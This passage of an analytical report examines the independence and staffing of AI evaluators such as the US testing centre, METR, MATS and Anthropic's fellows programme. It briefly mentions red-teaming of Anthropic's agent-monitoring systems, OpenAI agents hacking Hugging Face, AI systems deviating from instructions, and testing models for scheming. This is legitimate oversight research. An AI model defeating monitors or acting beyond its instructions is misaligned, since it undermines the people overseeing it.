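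A few days later the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company took them offline entirely. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House had first threatened controls after learning that Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source familiar with the administration's thinking blamed Anthropic for failing to appreciate the "ideological differences" between them.

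Government testing centres exist to inform decisions like this one. Fall's office seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what it could do. But in Transformer's account, the centre's tests made little difference, and the outcome depended on a struggle between people with access to the president, including Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders.

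The ban on publishing worried some Republicans. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*, asked the administration to let the centre publish its research where possible. He argued that published findings help other researchers, and pointed to the security flaws the centre had exposed in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese lab. He addressed the letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and sent a copy to Lutnick, whose department housed the centre.

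Fall resigned on 20 July. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*) that the appointment had always been temporary. In April, the department had introduced him as the centre's next director, who would help America lead the world in evaluating frontier models, without saying the job was temporary. Quartz (2026) noted that officials gave no reason for his departure. He may have planned to leave early, or tired of running an office that other people overruled.

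Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as the centre's acting director. The Commerce Department said it expected to announce a permanent director in the coming weeks. On 8 November, nearly four months after Fall's resignation, the Associated Press report in ABC News still described the post as vacant.

The publishing ban was nearly total, but in July NIST posted a preliminary assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The centre had carried it out with the UK institute. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited the assessment in an August letter to Lutnick (Khanna, 2026). But he complained that the centre had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which it was supposed to study under Trump's own AI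 plan. He also asked Lutnick to justify the removals of both Burns and Fall, though Commerce had described Fall's departure as a resignation.

### Money, staff and the White House

The centre has little money to resist any of this. Its regular budget is $10 million, the same as the ceiling Congress announced for it in March 2024, when it had barely begun to hire. Transformer put the British budget at almost six times the American one, while the Associated Press reported eight times. The two estimates differ mostly because of a $10 million government technology loan, spread over two years, which brings the centre's funds for 2026 to about $15 million.

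Transformer also reported that the British staff was more than three times the size of the American one, which would mean the US centre has a few dozen people. The Associated Press mentioned departures without giving names or numbers, so it is unclear whether the centre lost lab-trained researchers, career NIST scientists or administrators. The difference would matter because a centre this small could lose most of its knowledge of one kind of test if two or three people left.

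In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with Commerce had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to manage the centre jointly with him, which would have been around April, when Burns joined the centre and was removed.

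The arrangement described in November was looser. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House would alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to Trump might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible, since the centre had gained little from being in the Commerce Department.

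### Did keeping Burns out protect the centre?

A defender of the decision could point out that the centre tests Anthropic's models and that Burns had just left the company. He presumably still had friends there and might have held shares. Federal ethics law has ways of handling such conflicts, including recusal (staying out of decisions in which one has a personal interest), but a director recused from work on Anthropic's models could not have done much of the job.

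The dispute over export controls lends this argument some support. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that Anthropic announced the centre's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The administration lifted the controls after about two weeks. Anthropic's critics would have dismissed the finding if a former employee of the company had been running the centre, so it was more believable with Fall in charge.

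But the public heard about the finding from Anthropic. The White House had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments, so Anthropic could choose which of the testers' conclusions to mention and how to word them. An overseer that cannot publish loses much of its independence from the industry, regardless of where its director used to work.

The administration also did not seem to be trying to keep lab staff out. It kept Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI and had the most direct influence over the tests, and none of the reports about Burns suggests that anyone minded his own time at OpenAI. His connection to Anthropic, which the White House was fighting, seems to have disqualified him, though nobody has linked him to the company's contract dispute over how the Pentagon could use its models. A rule meant to keep the centre independent would have applied to every lab, and officials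 would have announced it before they hired him.

How much expertise the centre lost is less clear. Three months after Burns had gone, Transformer called the centre's technical staff some of the strongest in Washington. The same article noted that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on their newest models listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US centre. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds AI safety groups such as Resolution.

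Burns's removal can't explain much of the US centre's apparently weak record. The UK institute has far more money and people, and no director from a frontier lab. The US centre also does part of its testing in classified settings, so some of its results may have stayed secret. A director needs to hire good researchers, protect them and get ministers or presidents to listen, and Fall's record in government was reasonable preparation for that. Burns would have brought recent knowledge of how two labs train and test their models, which would have been most useful if he had worked closely with the testers.

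The larger harm may be to recruitment. An Anthropic researcher considering a job at the centre now faces both a big pay cut and the chance of losing the job in the first week for having worked at Anthropic. People at other labs might reasonably wonder whether their own employer will be out of favour next year. Any effect on recruitment would be hard to detect, because people who decide not to apply leave no record and the centre's tiny budget would put many of them off anyway.

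Burns's removal was more a sign of political control than a cause of it. Fall had served Trump before and had no tie to Anthropic, yet he still could not keep the centre's reports public or get its tests taken into account in June. A director from a lab might have argued the technical case better, but his tie to the lab would have given the White House an easy excuse to ignore him.

The centre was vulnerable because its duties are set by the administration rather than by statute. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill the House Science Committee considered in June, would write those duties into law, raise the centre's funding to $20 million and order a study of whether it should leave NIST. The bill would make the centre harder to abolish or underfund, but would not by itself stop a president from replacing the director.

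## METR, from a founder who left OpenAI to staff working inside Anthropic

METR grew out of the model-testing project that Beth Barnes led at Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC). No president or minister can dismiss her, so METR has been freer than the US centre to choose and keep its staff. It still needs the labs' permission to see anything they have not released.

### From OpenAI to Berkeley

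Barnes had experience of two labs when she left OpenAI in 2022. She had worked with DeepMind's chief scientist on scaling laws, which forecast how much models improve with more training data and computing power. According to her official METR biography, *Beth Barnes*, at OpenAI she helped develop safety targets and checked code-writing models for misalignment before release. Those checks were close to what METR does now, so she started with a fair idea of how a lab tests a model and what the lab might overlook.

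The idea for METR also dates from her time at OpenAI, where she realised that the field needed a research group outside the companies that could judge AI progress freely, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article from August 2026. Miles Brundage tells a similar story about AVERI.

The project's first safety tests, in 2022, came out of informal work with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to a later METR job advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*. Neither company had to give outsiders access. Barnes had just left OpenAI, and former OpenAI staff had founded Anthropic, so personal acquaintance probably helped the project gain access that a contract or law would provide in an older industry. An equally skilled tester who knew nobody at either company might have waited much longer.

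In September 2023 the project, then called ARC Evals, announced that it would leave ARC, and a week later it published its case for responsible scaling policies. It took the name METR that December, according to METR's *Updates*. In April 2024 Emma Abele became executive director and Barnes became head of research. Abele had joined as chief of staff a year earlier with a background in fluid mechanics and education, according to METR's *Emma Abele*. Someone with no known lab career therefore ran the organisation while a former OpenAI researcher directed its science, similar to how officials and lab recruits divided the work at the UK institute. Barnes has since become chief executive.

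METR had about 30 staff in April 2026, when a New York Times reporter visited its office in Berkeley. METR shares a co-working space there with various AI safety groups, according to *How do you measure an AI boom?*, The Star's reprint of the reporter's article. The AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2027* report had gone viral the year before, was one floor above. People who work there can spend the whole day among others who share their worries about AI, whether or not they have worked at a lab.

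### High pay and too few people

By August METR had 35 staff, and Barnes wanted several times as many. She told Business Insider that METR could raise the money it needed but couldn't find enough suitable people, even though it offered researchers up to $503,000 a year.

METR's *Member of Technical Staff*, an advertisement for researchers, offered $285,548 to $503,116. An earlier version, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, had offered $250,000 to $450,000, so METR raised both ends by more than a tenth within months. *METR DFIR Role* (Davi Ottenheimer, 2026) noted a higher range in September, $402,048 to $578,583, for a computer forensics specialist. The UK institute's best-paid engineers earn well under half of METR's top researcher salary.

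Her claim about money seems right. On 14 August METR announced it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. Paying all 35 staff the top researcher salary would cost about $17.6 million a year, so the new commitments alone would cover four years of salaries, not counting computing costs or new hires.

Staff are harder to recruit, partly because METR cannot offer shares. Chris Painter, METR's president, said its salaries were similar to the companies'. He thought more lab employees might join if governments created a clear system of regulation. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the staff shortage already limited how many questions the team could study.

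In an earlier online discussion, a METR staff member wrote that the labs' willingness to share access and information was a bigger constraint than METR's own capacity or expertise. That view and the later one that recruitment was the main problem could both have been correct when they were made. A small team could examine most of what the labs shared while they shared little, but in 2026 several labs gave METR far more to examine.

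METR had also narrowed its own pool of candidates. Barnes has said that she doesn't want to hire people away from other good safety work, and that she keeps track of whether METR is doing so. Because METR also can't match the equity that labs offer, it has to rely mostly on newcomers and on lab staff who already want to leave. Some of the shortage therefore comes from METR's reluctance to hire trained people from other safety groups, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that only the labs can train evaluators.

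### The dispute over where METR's staff came from

Barnes described her hiring policy in a 2026 forum discussion about whether METR had used up too much of the AI safety community's talent. She wrote that only around two or three of its current employees had been working full time on technical AI safety before they joined. Ben Pace, who has been around the effective altruism movement for at least a decade, disagreed. He recognised about half the names on the staff list as people who had spent four to eight years around AI safety, working on projects or looking for them. He named 14, including Barnes.

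Both can be right, because Barnes counted previous jobs and Pace counted membership of a community. Pace included Nikola Jurkovic because he had worked on AI safety projects while a student at Harvard. Barnes did not, because METR hired him straight from his undergraduate degree. Hjalmar Wijk had held summer fellowships at two institutes that studied risks from AI, but he joined METR partway through a doctorate in theoretical computer science and, as far as Barnes knew, had never had a full-time safety job.

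Her figure still looks slightly low. Of the people Pace named, she said she had been counting Daniel Filan and Lawrence Chan, and that he could count her too. She added David Rein, whom Pace had missed, as the clearest case, and conceded that Ajeya Cotra's years as a grant-maker might reasonably count. That makes four or five people, though she thought some were borderline. She also narrowed her original comment and admitted that the first version was an overstatement.

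Neither of them was counting former lab employees. Pace's biographies mention a frontier lab for only two of the 14, Barnes and Painter, who had both worked on safety at OpenAI in 2019. According to Barnes, Painter had only done part-time contract work with her. Pace's list also leaves out at least one recent lab employee. Tom Cunningham, an economist, was a data scientist at OpenAI from December 2023 and joined METR in October 2025, according to The Org, an online directory of company staff.

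If Barnes is roughly right, METR became a respected evaluator with a staff made up largely of people who had never held a full-time technical safety job, at a lab or elsewhere, and it trained them itself. That is encouraging for any outside body that wants to avoid hiring from labs. If Pace is also right, METR could have hired mostly from outside the labs and still absorbed much of their outlook through a shared community.

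By contrast, Barnes named, off the top of her head, 30 people at Anthropic with several years' experience of technical safety work, and expected to be wrong about two or so. She listed 21 of them as having come from safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. METR had about 30 employees in total that spring, so if her list is accurate, Anthropic had roughly as many experienced safety researchers as METR had staff.

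### Sorting 27 people by earlier employer

Counting the former lab employees at METR would require each person's employment history, and METR publishes few of these. METR also had two versions of its staff page online in late November 2026. One lists 27 technical staff, and the other lists 25, leaving out Joe Benton and Jason Kikta. It is unclear which is newer.

The people on the longer list can be sorted into three groups: those with a documented job at a frontier lab, those whose documented jobs were all elsewhere, and everyone else, who stay unknown. Contract work, lab funding and mentoring by lab staff don't count as jobs.

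| Earlier employment | Technical staff | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | Joe Benton (Anthropic), Tom Cunningham (OpenAI), Josh Engels (Google DeepMind) | 3 |
| Only other employers documented | Ajeya Cotra, Megan Kinniment | 2 |
| Unknown | All the others | 22 |

Only two of these five entries come from first-hand sources. Benton has written about his own career, and METR's *Megan Kinniment* lists her earlier employers as the Center on Long-Term Risk, the Future of Humanity Institute and 1DaySooner. Engels's history comes from press interviews, and Cunningham's comes from The Org, which lists him as starting at METR a month before he left OpenAI. Pace and Barnes discussed Cotra's years at Open Philanthropy in their exchange.

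The number of former lab employees on the list could be from 3 to 25, or 11% to 93%. The five known cases are a poor guide to the other 22, because the press is more likely to cover a researcher who resigns from Anthropic than one who comes from a university. The real share is probably well below the three in five among known cases.

A fourth person, Rif A. Saurous, very likely belongs in the first group. He is on METR's list, and a machine-learning researcher of the same name published for many years at Google. They are almost certainly the same man, but METR's page doesn't say where he worked before or when he joined.

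The list also covers a somewhat different group from the one Barnes and Pace argued about. Of the 14 people Pace named, only Cotra and Kinniment are among the 27. Barnes and Painter are in METR's leadership, and others may work outside the technical staff or have left. METR could settle most of this by adding a line about previous employment to each name.

Very different careers would look equivalent even in a complete table. Cunningham spent about two years at OpenAI, but he had already learned much of his profession at Facebook, at Twitter and in academic economics posts. Benton led a safety research team at Anthropic. Both are former lab employees, but an evaluator can learn far more from Benton's experience about how a lab tries to make its models safe.

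### Recruits from Anthropic and Google

Benton and Engels announced their moves in September 2026, within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reported that they were joining METR to investigate incidents in which AI systems deviate from people's instructions or intentions. Engels had worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind. Both men told NBC News that they wanted more transparency about such incidents.

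Benton believes competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. He would like the companies to slow down together, and thinks that even holding AI progress at its current pace could be a win. He expects researchers to be able to build the tools to verify such an agreement, but says the political will is missing, as is legal protection for companies that might break competition law by agreeing to slow down. He doubts that political will can develop while nobody outside the companies can see what they are doing, so he chose METR to help show that independent checks are possible.

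He blamed competition more than he blamed his former colleagues, many of whom he thinks want to do what is right for the world. Geoffrey Irving took nearly the same view when he moved from DeepMind to the UK institute. They are only two people, but they came from different labs and left more than two years apart. Both may be describing what they saw, though the view is also a comfortable one for someone with friends still at a lab.

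However, Benton also criticized Anthropic, writing that it had avoided, partly through luck, an incident as severe as the one at OpenAI, whose agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Someone hoping to go back would probably have left that out. He also wants AI companies, including Anthropic, to disclose how fast their models are improving, report near-misses, and submit to independent assessments of whether their safety plans meet a minimum standard. Evaluators often propose measures that would create work for evaluators, and these would create a lot of work for METR.

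He brings METR recent knowledge of how one lab does its safety research, which METR needs more than it used to. METR became known for measuring what models could do, and its early recruits evidently learned that work on the job. Former lab staff have an advantage in investigating an incident or judging a company's account of its own risks, because this work depends more on knowing where the company keeps its evidence and which explanations its engineers would find odd.

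### Working inside Anthropic

METR's staff had already worked inside companies for short periods. In early 2026, one of them spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. An Anthropic employee initiated the project, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Later that year, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks doing similar work at OpenAI.

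The next placement at Anthropic was much longer. METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their combined time equaled that of about two and a half full-time people, and they interviewed Anthropic's staff about 15 times. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it provided free use of its models for the work.

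Anthropic announced the arrangement on 15 October, two months after it began, writing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that six METR employees had company equipment, a workspace and internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Six people could easily add up to two and a half full-time posts if some worked part time or stayed only a few weeks.

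EconoTimes did not name the six. Their names would help outsiders judge the arrangement, since Benton left Anthropic about two weeks after METR's people arrived. If he joined the team, he would be assessing his own and his friends' recent work, but without him METR would lose the help of the person who knew Anthropic best. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports.

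#### Who can redact

Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's findings, according to EconoTimes. It can require METR to remove certain kinds of sensitive information. The two agree on those kinds in advance, but Anthropic alone decides whether a given passage falls into one of them.

METR described broader redaction powers when it published its results in November. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and in return METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. The two descriptions may differ because METR began the work before Anthropic announced its terms, or because the agreed categories are wide enough to cover nearly everything.

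METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

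METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though Bot Mutiny noted that METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Outsiders can read that conclusion but cannot check most of the evidence behind it. Because of the redactions, they have to trust the judgement of the people who saw that evidence, so those people's careers and friendships matter more. If Anthropic had let METR publish everything, a sceptical professor could have redone the analysis, and the original analysts' past employers would hardly matter.

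Some of METR's own staff may be unable to check the work either. The confidentiality policy that METR (2026) described in February sorts information into six levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about a lab's unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Labs would be unlikely to share secrets without such precautions. But the policy also means that a colleague with no ties to the lab may not see enough to object if the team is too lenient with the lab.

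Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. But bank examiners have legal authority, and a bank cannot ask the government for a more lenient one. Anthropic itself chose METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It says evaluators should be independent and should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. This addresses the evaluators' finances but not how well they know the company's staff.

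METR and Anthropic have had time to become familiar with each other. Besides the two placements, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. But METR is also one of the evaluators in OpenAI's pilot. Working with rival labs should make it less dependent on any one of them and give its staff a basis for comparison.

### The critics and METR's answers

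In September, Ottenheimer attacked METR over its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Three METR people had spent six days in total at OpenAI, using data that OpenAI had assembled and about $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact their report and also commented on its "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone", and METR incorporated the comments. Ottenheimer objected to placing researchers inside labs to investigate incidents, writing that "Embedding is the conflict, stated as the method." He compared the arrangement to an air-crash investigation in which the airline picks the flight recorder and edits the tone of the findings.

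His piece is mocking, but many of its facts come from METR's own disclosures. The point about tone is the most serious, and only a comparison of the drafts would show whether OpenAI's comments made the report clearer or just softened its tone. Nothing in the complaint depends on anyone's career, though, because a team of academics who had never met anyone at OpenAI would have had the same borrowed desks and limited data.

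Kevin Bass (2026) argued in a long post on X that METR, other safety groups and Anthropic all belong to one community whose members "just shuffle between organizations". Pace had also described a close community, but without accusing anyone. Bass claimed that METR was on Anthropic's payroll, reasoning that a foundation with a large holding of Anthropic shares funds much of this network. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier lab employees or at their direction. A donor who owns shares in a lab may still create a conflict of interest, but that does not put METR on the lab's payroll, and Bass gave no example of a finding that METR had changed.

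Painter answers such doubts by saying that METR is accountable to the public, not to any company. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are better evidence of this. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI automating research. The reviewers found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one, and they doubted that the survey was very informative anyway. METR also wrote an updated review because Anthropic was expected to revise its report, but it recommended that people read the original review.

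In November METR disagreed with Anthropic again, writing in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's mid-July models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research. METR would have had little reason to publish either criticism if it only wanted to please Anthropic.

But in both reviews METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. METR may well have been right, but because it agreed, neither review showed what its staff would do if they believed Anthropic should stop using a model. That would be much harder to tell people they had been sitting beside for weeks.

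METR itself has given the best evidence that its closeness to AI companies affects its work. For a pilot study in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR acknowledged in its report that its need for good working relationships with the companies had influenced the study's design and some smaller decisions. It let any company withdraw without the public finding out, challenged relatively few redactions, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main assessment. METR stood by its conclusions and pointed out that the companies had no right to approve this report, though they had that right over some earlier ones.

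It is ordinary caution for METR to leave out claims it cannot defend, but avoiding comparisons between companies is a bigger concession, since a government or a customer would find them very useful. METR said it made these choices because it needs cooperation. Hiring fewer people from labs would not remove that pressure, but a legal right of access might. Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

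## Recruits who never worked at a frontier lab

METR seems to have trained most of its staff itself. Whether other outside bodies could do the same depends on how many people learn AI safety research without working at a frontier lab, and how good they are. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), a research fellowship in Berkeley and London, is the largest source of such people. When it announced a new residency in August 2026, MATS said it had supported more than 630 researchers. That is about 18 times the number of staff METR had that month.

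### How MATS chooses and trains people

MATS began in late 2021 with a pilot for about five people, including Ryan Kidd, now MATS's co-executive director. Its Summer 2026 programme had 100 mentors and places for 120 fellows.

About 2,200 people applied for those places. According to an unsigned analysis of selection data from MATS (2026), a language model screened and scored the applications, and roughly 600 people then applied to work with particular mentors. The mentors ranked their candidates and MATS made about 120 offers. For the winter 2027 programme, MATS also set a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants for experimental work faced further tests of coding and "research taste", the ability to pick questions worth studying.

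No stage requires experience at a lab. In a January 2026 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd said that the median fellow was 27. About 20% had no bachelor's degree yet, and about 15% already had a doctorate.

The selection is less precise than its many stages suggest. Across three cohorts, a coding test predicted who got in but not how highly mentors later rated their work. All the application data together explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. This may be partly because people with low scores rarely got in, so nobody knows how they would have done. The ratings are also crude, since they mostly reflect a mentor's overall impression. Still, an outside body that hired on a coding test alone would probably pick some of the wrong people. METR uses a coding test too, but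 its *Careers* page also describes take-home work, interviews and a paid trial of about two days. The page doesn't list lab experience as a requirement.

Fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks working full time on a research project. They meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and a research manager helps keep the project moving. In winter 2027 they will receive a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 for computing, and free housing. About three-quarters of fellows continue for another six to 12 months, according to MATS (2026), so a typical fellow leaves with roughly a year of supervised research. That is much less research experience than a doctorate provides, but METR has hired people who had less.

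### Where the alumni work

Of the people who finished MATS before 2026, 75% now work in AI alignment, transparency or security, either at labs or outside them. In 2025 MATS announced that more than 200 alumni worked at a group of employers that included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK institute, RAND, Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research. It did not say how many worked at each, so most of them could be at labs or most could be at outside bodies. MATS says other alumni have gone to universities and the US government.

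Many MATS fellows would have preferred to work at a lab. A reader pointed out in the discussion of *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that fellows' three favourite employers in a career survey from that winter were Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. Most people in one 2024 group had aimed for a frontier lab, but *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* found no clear case of someone who had planned to join one and succeeded. By December 2024, 33% of the group were doing independent research, 22% were studying for doctorates, 17% had no job, and 6% worked at technical safety organisations.

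Labs have hired faster since then. Kidd said in January 2026 that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year. In August, MATS announced a residency that supports experienced researchers for six to 24 months and is open to alumni "temporarily unable to join a frontier lab". MATS didn't explain what might prevent them from joining, but the phrase suggests that its staff see a lab job as a normal next step.

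Many recruits who have never worked at a frontier lab hope to get a job at one later, so career incentives may affect them more than they affect someone like Joe Benton, who has already left a lab. This weakens the case for hiring them, even though they have no former lab to be loyal to.

Some alumni also go on to build the models. Two respondents to the 2024 survey *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model.

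Outside bodies could not simply fill their vacancies from the other alumni, because their main shortage is of senior staff. For MATS, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They described many talented junior researchers and too few experienced people to supervise them. A senior researcher can train only a few juniors well, so organisations prefer to hire people who need little supervision. Some also thought a three-month fellowship was too short to show whether someone could work without close guidance.

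The labs have this shortage too. Kidd believed that one manager on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18 people reporting to them. But labs can attract experienced researchers with shares, so the shortage probably hurts outside bodies more.

### Mentors from the labs

MATS fellows train outside the frontier labs, often under mentors who work at one. The *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream*, part of MATS's summer 2026 programme, listed 13 mentors. Despite the stream's name, all of them worked at Anthropic, which therefore supplied more than a tenth of the programme's mentors.

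The share from all the labs was higher, because Google DeepMind researchers also mentor fellows. Neel Nanda, who has led DeepMind's work on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), has supervised about 60 fellows, nearly a tenth of everyone MATS has trained. Fellows can also choose mentors from outside the labs, including staff of the UK institute, METR and Redwood Research.

Mentors influence which questions fellows study. Anthropic runs the Megastream's opening session, where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and other groups pitch projects. Fellows can pitch their own ideas and have about a week to try projects out before stating their preferences. But most fellows are new to the field and will probably learn from the pitches which problems count as important. In three months, a fellow could acquire a milder version of Geoffrey Irving's "AI lab blinders"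 without working at a lab.

MATS could probably fill its places without mentors from the labs, but it would have to use mentors whom its advisory committee had rated lower. For the winter of 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for a total of 223 fellows, while MATS expected to accept only 80 fellows. The committee, made up of 20 to 40 researchers, strategists and heads of organisations, advises MATS on which mentors to choose.

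Mentors' recommendations might be harder to replace. Teichman's interviewees trusted a reference from a researcher they knew more than credentials, interviews or publications. In a 2025 MATS survey of 123 alumni, 21 said the programme had helped them through a mentor's reference, 24 through professional connections and 32 through better research or technical skills. Alumni chose whether to answer, so successful ones are probably overrepresented.

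When an evaluator hires a fellow on an Anthropic mentor's recommendation, someone at Anthropic has helped choose who will examine Anthropic. The reference may well be accurate, and the mentor has no obvious reason to promote a weak candidate. But mentors naturally think well of people who share their view of which problems matter, and a fellow who thought the whole research agenda was a mistake might get a less favorable reference.

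Whether a mentor works at a lab or outside one can also change quickly. The 11 mentors listed for MATS's autumn 2026 *Anthropic* stream include Joe Benton, who had left for METR before the programme began, and Fabien Roger, who had worked at Redwood Research before he joined Anthropic.

### Anthropic's own fellows

In early 2025 Anthropic piloted a similar programme for 10 to 15 people. More than 200 have now taken part, according to Anthropic's latest call for applications. Fellows spend four months on a safety project with an Anthropic mentor and get about $15,000 a month for computing. They don't need a doctorate, published papers or experience in machine learning.

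So the two programmes look for similar people and train them in similar ways. They differ more in who benefits afterwards. Over 35% of Anthropic's past fellows later joined the company to work on safety full time. If that rate held for all 200 fellows, Anthropic has hired about 70 people this way, twice METR's staff in August. An earlier Anthropic job notice put the figure at over 40%, but that included offers that some fellows may have turned down.

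The fellows' working conditions are good evidence about what people need a lab for. Anthropic said at the programme's launch that fellows would not officially be its employees. According to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* listing, they mostly use open models and public interfaces, so they have roughly the same tools as a researcher at a university or a nonprofit. Anthropic still found many of them good enough to hire, and it used some of their work. For example, one fellow's method for responding quickly to new ways of breaking a model's safeguards became a key part of the protections on Anthropic's more dangerous models.

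Anthropic's mentors knew which problems the company was facing and could steer fellows towards them. An outside body would find this hard to copy, and even with the same tools and equally clever recruits, it might spend months on a problem that a lab had already solved.

### Apollo Research and Redwood Research

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, came to AI safety from a doctorate in machine learning at the University of Tübingen. He was a MATS fellow before he and several others founded Apollo in 2023, and MATS quotes him saying that Apollo almost certainly would not exist without the programme. Another founder, Lee Sharkey, now works at Goodfire, according to Cognitive Revolution. Apollo has since hired other MATS alumni. Frontier labs have asked it to test their models for scheming.

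Buck Shlegeris, Nate Thomas and Bill Zito started Redwood Research in 2021. Shlegeris had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for theoretical work on AI alignment. Redwood's researchers have included Roger and Ryan Greenblatt, who also mentors MATS fellows. The UK institute and several labs have taken up Redwood's work on AI control.

Redwood is the more striking case. A company can hire an outside tester, skilled or not, simply because an outsider's report is more believable. Labs had no such reason to adopt a small nonprofit's line of research, so they presumably thought it was useful. Kidd named Shlegeris and Paul Christiano as examples of the rare people who open up new areas of safety research. Christiano had worked at OpenAI, but Shlegeris had not worked at a frontier lab, so a lab career is evidently not essential even for such work.

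The successes of Redwood and Apollo don't show how often such groups succeed. MATS counts more than 30 organisations and research teams that its alumni have helped to found, and most are much less well known than Apollo. The founders of Redwood and Apollo didn't need jobs at a lab, but they belonged to the community that supplies the labs with safety researchers. Redwood and Anthropic staff both pitch projects to MATS fellows, and people have moved between the two organisations.

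### Universities, security agencies and software firms

Universities teach most of the mathematics and machine learning that an evaluator needs, but companies hire most of the graduates. According to Stanford University's AI Index, about 71% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2022, up from about 41% in 2011. These figures are dated and cover every kind of company, so they are a poor guide to how many people join frontier labs today. But they suggest that an outside body recruiting new PhDs has to compete with companies.

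Academics often have ties to industry as well. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, cite a 2020 study that found that a large majority of computer science professors had worked for big technology companies or received money or awards from them. They also criticise an article by 17 researchers that called for a high standard of evidence before governments adopted far-reaching AI rules. Five of the 17 had undisclosed business affiliations, including a senior research post at Meta and co-founder stakes in AI start-ups. A note was later added to the article stating that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but without details.

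A professor may therefore have more to gain from lenient rules than someone who left a lab years ago and sold their shares. The three critics are not neutral either. One of them, David Krueger, now campaigns on AI risk. But the affiliations are easy to check, and the criticism doesn't depend on his opinions.

People from security agencies are less likely to have ties to frontier labs. The UK institute has hired some, and in 2026 MATS also began looking for applicants with backgrounds in national security, cybersecurity, biosecurity and nuclear policy. An expert on bioweapons doesn't need to know how a company trained a model to judge whether the model's answer would help someone build one.

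Ordinary software firms are a good source of engineers. Teichman's interviewees found that senior engineers got far more out of AI coding tools than juniors did, because they noticed when the code was badly designed. Juniors tended to accept bad code, which someone then had to rewrite. An evaluator whose tests run for hours on complicated software needs engineers with this judgement, which they can learn at almost any company that maintains a large product.

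Policy work depends on a different kind of experience. Teichman's interviewees complained that many technically strong candidates did not know which government agencies existed or how officials made policy, and thought candidates could learn this only by working in government. This finding is less certain because he interviewed fewer people about policy jobs than about technical ones. It does fit the UK institute's practice of giving its top job to people from government.

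### Which jobs need someone from a lab

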